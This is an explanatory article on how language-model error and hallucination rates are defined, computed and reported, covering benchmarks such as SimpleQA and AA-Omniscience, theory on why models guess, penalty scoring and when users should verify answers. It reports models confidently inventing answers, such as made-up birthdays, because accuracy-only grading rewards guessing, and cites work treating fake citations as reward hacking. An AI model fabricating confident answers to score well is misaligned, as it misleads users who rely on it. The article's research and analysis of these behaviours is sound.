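# Error Rates as a Measure of Language-Model Reliability, and How to Report Them to Users

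## What counts as an error, and what the errors are divided by

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true, so developers and outside testers try to measure how often it is false. They give the model a fixed set of questions (a benchmark), compare its responses with known answers, and publish the percentage that were wrong as the error rate.

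To calculate an error rate, testers must decide which responses count as wrong and which total to divide them by. Testers differ on both. One set of results from 2025 gives an error rate of 26%, 33% or 54% for the same model on the same questions, depending only on the divisor.

### Right, partly right, wrong, or no answer

The usual grading scheme comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) sort each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A language model does the grading, given the response and the reference answer. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look the answer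 up online. A response is still incorrect if it hedges a wrong claim, for example by naming Weghorst and adding that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure".

Some testers add a fourth grade for near misses. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, illustrate the grades with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a response that the model is not certain without checking a source is an abstention.

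There are enough borderline cases to change a model's score. Google researchers cleaning up SimpleQA found that its grader marked 8,333 wrong as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019, when the reference answer was 8,282. Their paper, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), rewrote such reference answers to accept a range. On the same 1,073 questions, that change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score is the average of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over those attempted.) The researchers also instructed the grader to treat a list of guesses, with no commitment to one, as an abstention, so that a model gains nothing by listing several answers.

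Whether a model gives a wrong answer or abstains also depends partly on its instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell every model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such instructions can have a large effect. The researchers gave two fairly small models questions in many different wordings. Of the questions the models got wrong, 36% were answered wrongly in every wording without any expression of doubt. That share fell to 4%, without further training, when the researchers added an instruction that invited "I don't know".

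Most people now call these errors "hallucinations", but the word is, or should be, narrower than "error". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Its example is a chatbot that, when asked for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles with full confidence, all wrong. The word implies that the reader gets no warning of the error. Kim and colleagues want to define hallucination solely as "confident incorrectness" and to count answers such as "I am not sure but maybe ..." separately. Under their definition, a hedged guess of van Dijk would be an error on SimpleQA but not a hallucination.

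Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 thought that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, and four said they had done so in their own work. Most current usage fits a loose definition of hallucination as a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. But on both SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, a "hallucination rate" is a count of wrong answers, regardless of how sure each one sounded.

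### Three ratios from one table

With the responses sorted, the remaining choice is the divisor. Three are in common use:

- **Overall error rate:** wrong answers divided by all questions asked, including those the model declined to answer.
- **Error rate among answers given:** wrong answers divided by right plus wrong answers. Abstentions drop out.
- **Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis):** wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which means wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions together.

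OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, both answering without web search. Newer models have long overtaken them, but these two abstain at such different rates that the arithmetic is easy to see. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
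| Wrong (overall error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Error rate among answers given | 26 / 48 = 54% | 75 / 99 = 76% |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% |
| Right minus wrong (net score) | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two points, but it trails on every measure that takes account of wrong answers, usually by a wide margin. Out of every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than the other model, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. OpenAI attributes the difference to guessing, which scoring by accuracy rewards.

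*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests what models can recall about particular people, places and things, reports that two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both got 38.8% of the questions right. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

The overall error rate includes abstentions in its denominator, so a model that abstains often can have a low rate even if many of its answers are wrong. The overall rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini is 26%, but 54% of the answers it gave were wrong, and the 54% figure is the one that applies to a user who already has an answer on the screen. The overall rate equals the error rate among answers given multiplied by coverage, the share of questions the model answers (here, 54% × 48% ≈ 26%). A developer can therefore lower the overall rate by improving the answers or simply by having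 the model give fewer of them. For this reason, Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, which sets out these ratios as formulas, insists that accuracy among answers given must always be read together with coverage.

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is the easiest to misread. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of its benchmark, describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly "when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing". A rate of 99% for o4-mini means that when the model didn't produce the right answer, it almost never declined to answer. It doesn't mean that 99% of its answers were false, since it got 24% of the questions right. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer when it doesn't know. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current ranking, at 8%.

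The ratios can rank two models in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the developer's report on the models' tests and known faults at release, gives SimpleQA results for the full-sized gpt-5-thinking (55% right, 40% wrong) and the tiny gpt-5-thinking-nano (11% right, 31% wrong). The tiny model has the lower overall error rate, and its lead is larger on Artificial Analysis's rate, about 35% against 89%. But 74% of the answers it gave were wrong, against 42% for the full-sized model, so the full-sized model is the better choice for someone looking for a fact.

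These distinctions matter because publishers use the same label for different ratios. OpenAI's system card uses "hallucination rate" for wrong answers out of all questions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses it for wrong answers out of those attempted, and Artificial Analysis uses it for its own ratio. On the same test, these definitions give o4-mini a "hallucination rate" of 75%, 76% or 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini one of 26%, 54% or 33%, respectively. A reader who compares two companies' figures without checking the divisor therefore learns very little.

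The net score in the last row, from Artificial Analysis, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with abstentions counting as zero. It runs from −100 to 100, and a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. A model that refused every question would score 0, an oddity that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. That score would have placed it fourth out of 36 in their first ranking, in 2025.

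### Long answers, and what counts as the truth

SimpleQA's questions have one-line answers. Real responses often run to several paragraphs and may contain dozens of statements, so testers first split them into separate claims. Bang and colleagues divide a sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan into three claims: that it features a chrysanthemum, that its background is white, and that it is square. The original sentence also described the design as smaller than on a similar flag, but that detail was lost in the split. The tester can then report a claim-level rate, the share of claims that are false, or a response-level rate, the share of responses with at least one false claim.

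The share of responses with at least one error is normally much higher than the share of claims that are false. If 2% of claims are false and errors fall at random, a response with 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but the gap stays wide. Improvements also differ between the two measures. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that the share of claims with any error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main, the faster model in the GPT-5 family, than for its predecessor GPT-4o. The share of responses with at least one major error was 44% lower. Both figures accurately describe the same upgrade, although the second excludes minor errors. OpenAI calls the claim-level figure the "hallucination rate".

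Whether an answer is an error also depends on what the grader checks it against. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without documents or web search, and the grader checks the answer against the facts. In a grounded test, the model receives documents, and the grader checks whether they support the answer. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user who asks where, according to the document, they were held. The answer "Paris" is true but fails the test because the document doesn't support it.

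Bang and colleagues count some false answers as factual errors but not as hallucinations. In their example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Games. By late 2024 that answer is false, but they don't call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose to settle such disputes by having researchers state the reference "world" for every test, meaning the body of facts or text that the grader treats as true. That seems right, and it would help readers avoid some false comparisons. Haas and colleagues found that the best model got 55% right from memory on their cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, while models with access to tools such as web search came close to perfect, so an error rate measured without tools is a poor guide to the reliability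 of a chatbot that searches before it answers.

### From a rate to a single answer

A model's error rate among answers given is an average, and the risk of error may differ from one answer to the next. A 10% rate could describe 1,000 answers that each have a 10% chance of being wrong, or 900 that are certain to be right and 100 that are certain to be wrong. The rate therefore doesn't establish that the answer a user is reading has a 10% chance of being wrong. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) treats risk in groups of people the same way, as the average of the members' individual risks, which may differ.

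There is also no single true probability that a given answer is wrong. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) concludes that an individual risk is always relative to the information used to assess it. Someone who knows only which model wrote the answer may reasonably say 10%. Someone who also knows that the question was about an obscure person's birthday should give a higher figure, and someone who has looked the birthday up will say 0% or 100%. Dawid still considers the concept of individual risk deeply problematic, but usable with care.

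Even the average error rate changes from one user to the next. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows from software engineering the idea of an operational profile, a description of which requests a user makes and how often. As a hypothetical example, a model might be wrong on 2% of everyday questions and 40% of obscure ones. A user who asks 95 everyday questions for every five obscure ones will then see an error rate of about 4%, while a user who asks equal numbers of each will see 21%.

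A benchmark's mix of questions seldom matches ordinary use. SimpleQA excluded any question that OpenAI's models got right on all four tries, so its questions are skewed by design towards ones that models get wrong. This makes it good at telling models apart, but its error rates are probably well above what most people meet in daily use.

Users would like a figure for the answer at hand instead. A model's confidence is a probability that a given answer is right, either stated by the model or computed from its internal workings. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so in Wei and colleagues' example, answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time.

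## Theory: why models guess, and when an answer is safe to rely on

Language models often give a specific answer when they have little chance of being right. In 2025 a researcher asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to reply only if it knew. On three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The example comes from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, which offers the best-known explanation of such guesses. A revised version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The argument covers two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to make it more useful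 and truthful, choosing between versions partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none, and that post-training fails to remove them because most benchmarks reward guessing.

### Errors from learning to predict text

The proof compares writing text with what turns out to be an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Suppose that half of a test consists of valid statements and the other half of plausible false ones, picked at random. A pretrained model can sort them, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might write. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The sorting rule accepts a statement as valid if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then prove that:

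error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two arises because the same mistake counts for more in generation than in the sorting test. The rule accepts a false statement only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's 1/(2|E|) share of the sorting test. The other mistake is to reject a valid statement because the model gives it a low probability. If such statements make up much of real text, low-probability statements must also make up much of a calibrated model's output. Few of those are valid, so most of that output will be false.

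The two terms subtracted at the end are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is below 1%. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of real text that does. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, because if it were large, scaling the high probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such changes.

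A pretrained model will therefore make errors wherever true and false statements look alike. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. For arbitrary facts of this kind, the bound depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. It builds on Alan Turing's idea of estimating the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of observations that have occurred only once. If many people's birthdays appear only once in the data, such as in an obituary, many others are probably missing from it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

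The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly s, so the bound can't be raised much. They count abstentions as valid, so this is an overall error rate. They assume that each subject comes up as often in users' questions as in the training data, and expect more errors where it doesn't.

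Facts that appear only once in the training text explain only some of the errors. Authors list their papers on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so most references should appear more than once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A poor internal representation can cause other errors too. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning and spells the word letter by letter, gets it right. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. The proof doesn't cover these errors because it assumes that the text is true.

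In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one, on film facts from the IMDb database and varied how often the facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. In the theory, the minimum share of false statements is the once-seen share minus miscalibration. Miscalibration also rose, so the result is consistent with the theory. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, a statistically significant reduction in six of eight set-ups. The experiments are small and artificial, but they support the theory's main prediction.

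Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a developer can't avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They use an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and find that hallucination depends on how much of a model's output does not occur in its training data. A model that produces new statements will very probably produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone doesn't prevent this. They assume, among other things, that the data gives no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. This assumption fits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can work out sums it has never seen.

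### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a date. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering is better however small *p* is. As OpenAI notes, a blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Web search doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

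Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades responses to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Under the grading instructions, a response that doesn't help solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and "I don't know" would probably fall into this category. A fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

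They also tested whether grading by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces errors. Four models, one each from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, answered the SimpleQA questions twice. Each then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61% but raised its net score (right minus wrong) from 43 to 52. Across the four models, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points and the net score rose by 7 to 23, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method for all of them.

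That experiment shows that accuracy penalises caution, but not how much of today's guessing results from such scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly criticises Kalai and colleagues for naming both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes without separating the two empirically. Developers also train models on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), an economic model of such comparisons, finds that they can sustain truthful answers from a system that has access to the relevant information, though answers may depart from the truth depending on how the evaluation works. The incentive to guess is therefore probably weaker in some parts of post-training than on a typical leaderboard.

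### A penalty for wrong answers

OpenAI proposes to choose a confidence threshold *t* and score each response as follows:

- right answer: +1
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is higher than the zero points for abstaining if *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The term −*pt* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *p* > *t*, so answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above the threshold.

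For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = +0.60 | Answer |

A threshold of zero means no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, which produces the net score, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. Testers can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a model gets 0.75 points for abstaining, so it should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

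Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that several Indian entrance exams use or have used, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. OpenAI adds that testers should state the penalty in the question, and on the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. Without a stated penalty, a model that abstains more often may be right for some users and one that guesses more often may be right for others, so a ranking has to favour one of them arbitrarily.

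Stating the scoring rule in the prompt can greatly change a model's overall error rate. In a test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions and answered 21% wrongly when it had no information about the scoring. When told that abstaining would earn nothing and that it should make its best guess, it abstained on 1.5% and answered 77% wrongly. Its accuracy rose from 16% to 22%.

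A model that is told the penalty for a wrong answer may still misjudge its chance of being right. The four models in the main experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. But unless they also compared two answers, they all had negative scores with penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. A model could respond well to stated penalties in tests and still guess too readily in a normal conversation.

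### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no scoring rule or training method can eliminate hallucination entirely. They adapt a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all possible models, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question must instead differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

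The proof is sound, but it defines the "correct answers" only to contradict the models, so it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about any particular thing people want to know. Xu and colleagues do give concrete examples, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles each time *n* increases by one, so a model with limited computing time must eventually fail. They also note that the main theorem doesn't apply to models that get information from databases or search engines.

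*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a different approach to the proof, tracing the problem to how models draw inferences. It contrasts this with an earlier argument by Banerjee and colleagues that no model can detect all of its own hallucinations, which it interprets as an argument that checking every fact in real time is impossible.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model may fail on infinitely many inputs but argue that this matters little in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions more than a million words long, but almost nobody asks one. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination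 can be made as close to zero as one likes. The proof requires some prior knowledge of how long the inputs will be but no assumptions about how facts relate to each other, so the result is very general. However, the data required could be far more than anyone can collect. The result doesn't conflict with the bound on birthdays, which concerns facts missing from the data.

OpenAI replies that a model can abstain. A program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could answer what they cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. On this view, errors are inevitable only for a model that keeps the calibration it gets from pretraining, and post-training can change that. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they maintain that any model that answers some questions beyond its training data "will hallucinate in some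 formal world", which need not resemble ours.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, proves that for a standard system of axioms for arithmetic, no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they disprove. A program that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms settle. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and has no bearing on how often real models hallucinate.

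The two sides mostly answer different questions. The impossibility proofs concern systems that must answer every question, or every question of a certain kind, while OpenAI's reply concerns systems that may leave questions unanswered. A model can therefore avoid hallucinating, but perhaps only by declining more questions than users would accept. How many it must decline depends on how well it can tell its doubtful answers from its sound ones, and that has to be measured by experiment. OpenAI thinks telling them apart can be easier than being accurate, and that small models may even have an advantage. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

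### When to check an answer

A user who has received an answer must decide whether to rely on it or check it first. Let *e* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *v* the cost of checking, with *L* and *v* in the same units, such as minutes or dollars. Suppose for now that a check always catches an error. Relying on the answer costs *e* × *L* on average, and checking costs *v*, so the user should check when:

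e × L > v

Here is the calculation for a 2% chance of error and a checking cost of 1:

| | Loss of 10 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without checking | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 |
| Cost of checking | 1 | 1 |
| Better choice | Rely on it | Check it |
| Chance of error at which the choice changes | 10% | 0.1% |

The smaller loss might apply to someone settling an argument about a film, and the larger one to someone looking up the dose of a medicine. Both face the same error rate, but it is reasonable for the first person to trust the model and for the second to distrust it, because their losses fall on either side of 50, where the choice changes.

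A more accurate model doesn't necessarily change what a user should do. Halving the error rate to 1% would change neither decision in the table, and the second user would need a twentyfold improvement before it made sense to rely on the model. Making answers easier to check can have a larger effect. If a link to the source cut the effort of checking from 1 to 0.1, even the answer about the film would be worth checking.

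Real checks also miss some errors. A check that catches only half of them prevents half of the expected loss, so the user should check when half of *e* × *L* exceeds *v*. With a 2% chance of error, this raises the loss at which checking becomes worthwhile from 50 to 100 times *v*.

The rule depends on the chance that this particular answer is wrong. The overall error rate understates that chance if the model often abstains, and even the error rate among answers given is only an average. Suppose a user gets 100 answers, of which 90 have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and ten have a 15.5% chance. The average is 2%. If an error costs $20 and a check costs $1, a user who went by the average would never check, because the expected loss per answer is only $0.40 (0.02 × $20). The expected loss over the 100 answers would be $40. Checking everything would cost $100. But a user who could identify the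 ten risky answers and check only those would pay $10 for the checks and expect to lose $9 on the rest, a total of $19. A good confidence figure for each answer would therefore be worth more to this user than a more precise average.

### Weighting errors by severity

So far, every wrong answer has counted as equally harmful, which is rarely true in practice. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than a false statement about an elevator's weight limit. To allow for this, a user can multiply the chance of each kind of error by the harm it would do and add up the results.

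Suppose that a minor error causes a loss of 5 and a serious one a loss of 1,000. Model A makes minor errors in 4% of its answers and no serious ones, so its expected loss per answer is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. Model B makes minor errors in 0.9% of its answers and serious ones in 0.1%, so its expected loss is 0.009 × 5 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.045. B is wrong a quarter as often as A, but its expected loss is about five times as high. If checking an answer adds a loss of 1, it's best to rely on A's answers unchecked and, by a small margin, to check B's.

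OpenAI admits that its own scheme ignores such differences, and calls the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". It considers a penalty that matches real harm impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a good objection to using one severity-weighted score for everyone, since a wrong date may be harmless in a quiz but do serious harm in a court filing. It's a weaker objection to counting minor and serious errors separately, because users could then decide how heavily to weigh each kind. But serious errors may be rare enough for a test to miss. If they occur independently in one answer in 1,000, a test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none.

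## Controlled tests from memory: factual questions without documents or search

A closed-book test can measure both how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know. In 2026 the leading models answered far more questions correctly on such tests than the leading models of a year earlier. They still differ enormously in how often they guess when they don't know the answer, from hardly ever to most of the time.

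### Writing and grading the questions

For the 2025 version of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose six domains that together account for 44% of American wages: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They divided these into 42 topics and gathered recent, authoritative sources on each, such as official documentation. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 then turned the sources into 6,000 questions. Each question had to have one short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number, that an expert could know without having read that particular source.

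Some drafts failed these requirements. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about copper output at the Bingham Canyon mine as too ambiguous, and another about when the Python 3.13 documentation had last changed, because the answer is a fact about a web page, not about programming. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to make sure the final set was hard.

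The model under test receives the topic, the question and a short instruction to reply with "JUST the answer (no explanation)" and to make it clear if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools. A second model grades the reply. The original grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced it in August 2026.

The original grading rules are strict but not entirely consistent. An answer of "1.5" is marked wrong if the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program. "100.2 million" is marked right for a reference answer of 100 million, but "28.1 million" is marked only partly right for 28 million. Such inconsistencies affect accuracy more than the error rate, because a partly right answer doesn't count as wrong.

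In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between the leading models, and corrected or clarified others. It also removed the 600 questions it had published in 2025, which developers could have used in training, and added new ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1 although the models haven't changed, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

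Most of the questions remain private, but a new sample is public. When version 1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991 and the average gap was 0.2 points. The sample was therefore a very good guide to the full test at release, but it may become less accurate if developers train on it.

People wrote SimpleQA's questions, which are closer to trivia than to professional knowledge. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December 2025 that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up version, had risen from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro probably answered nearly all of the other 27.9% incorrectly, since it abstained on only about 1% of the original SimpleQA questions in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

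### From 5 points to 67 in a year

In the first AA-Omniscience results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models had a positive net score. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, 4.8. GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore got about 49% of all questions wrong, and Grok 4 about 39%.

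Answering correctly and abstaining when unable to do so turned out to be separate abilities. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got 16% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, the lowest of all the models. It got about 22% of the questions wrong, for a net score of about −6. That is better than GPT-5's −10, although Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly. Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate but not consistently less likely to guess. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a better net score than larger and newer ones from the Chinese company Moonshot because it abstained more often.

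Scores then rose quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a net score of 40, seven points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and attributed the gain mainly to higher accuracy. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its maximum reasoning setting. Its accuracy at two lower settings is 78% and 77%, so extra reasoning evidently does little to help a model recall a fact.

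Some of the rise since 2025 may come from how the questions were selected. The first version favoured questions that the models of the time got wrong. A later model of equal ability, but with different gaps in its knowledge, would probably have scored somewhat higher because the questions were not chosen to target those gaps. But this effect is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the jump in the best accuracy from 39% to 79%, especially as version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

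Fable 5.2's score also measures a service more than a single model. Anthropic's safeguards can send flagged requests to a different model, and Artificial Analysis runs its tests with this fallback switched on. With Fable 5, the fallback was used in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's whole set of benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions in tests such as AA-Omniscience. Keeping the fallback on is arguably the right way to test for ordinary users, who get the same fallback, but it makes the scores a slightly less exact measure of Fable's own factual recall.

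### Equal net scores, ten times the errors

On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same net score, 46.3 and 46.1, but they reach it in very different ways.

The accuracy and hallucination rate for these two models in the table below come from a vendor's page, not from Artificial Analysis, but they are consistent with what Artificial Analysis has published. Its leaderboard lists a rate of 4% for Argon, and its September test of Fable 5.1 on the original questions found an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For Fable 5.2, the other figures are approximate because they are calculated from its published accuracy and net score, which are both rounded. The remaining rows are calculated from the figures given.

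| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 68.4% | 48.3% | 79% |
| Wrong (overall error rate) | 22.1% | 2.2% | 12% |
| Abstained or partly right | 9.5% | 49.5% | 9% |
| Error rate among answers given | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | 70.0% | 4.3% | 57% |
| Net score (penalty of 1 per error) | 46.3 | 46.1 | 67 |
| Score with a penalty of 0.5 | 57.3 | 47.2 | 73 |
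| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2.0 | 41.6 | 43 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −130.7 | 28.3 | −29 |

Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 20 more right than Argon and about 20 more wrong, so only about half of its 40 additional answers are right. In the net score, these additional right and wrong answers almost completely cancel out.

A ranking by net score suits only users who think a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good. Jackson and colleagues mention halving the penalty as a possible change to the benchmark, which would put Fable 5.1 ten points ahead of Argon. A penalty of 3, which fits a user who wants an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right, would put Argon 40 points ahead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 leads Argon by 21 points on the net score, but is only about level with it at a penalty of 3 and far behind at a penalty of 9.

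We can also compare the models by how much work they leave to the user. Suppose someone relies on every answer a model gives and looks up the rest, with partly right answers counted as abstentions. Compared with Argon, Fable 5.1 saves this person about 40 look-ups per hundred questions but causes about 20 more errors, so it is the better choice only if an error is less than twice as bad as a look-up. Fable 5.2 saves as many look-ups and causes about ten more errors than Argon, so it is the better choice only if an error is less than about four times as bad as a look-up. Either Fable model would probably suit someone settling an argument about a film, but someone checking the dose of a medicine should choose Argon, or look up the answer whichever model gave it.

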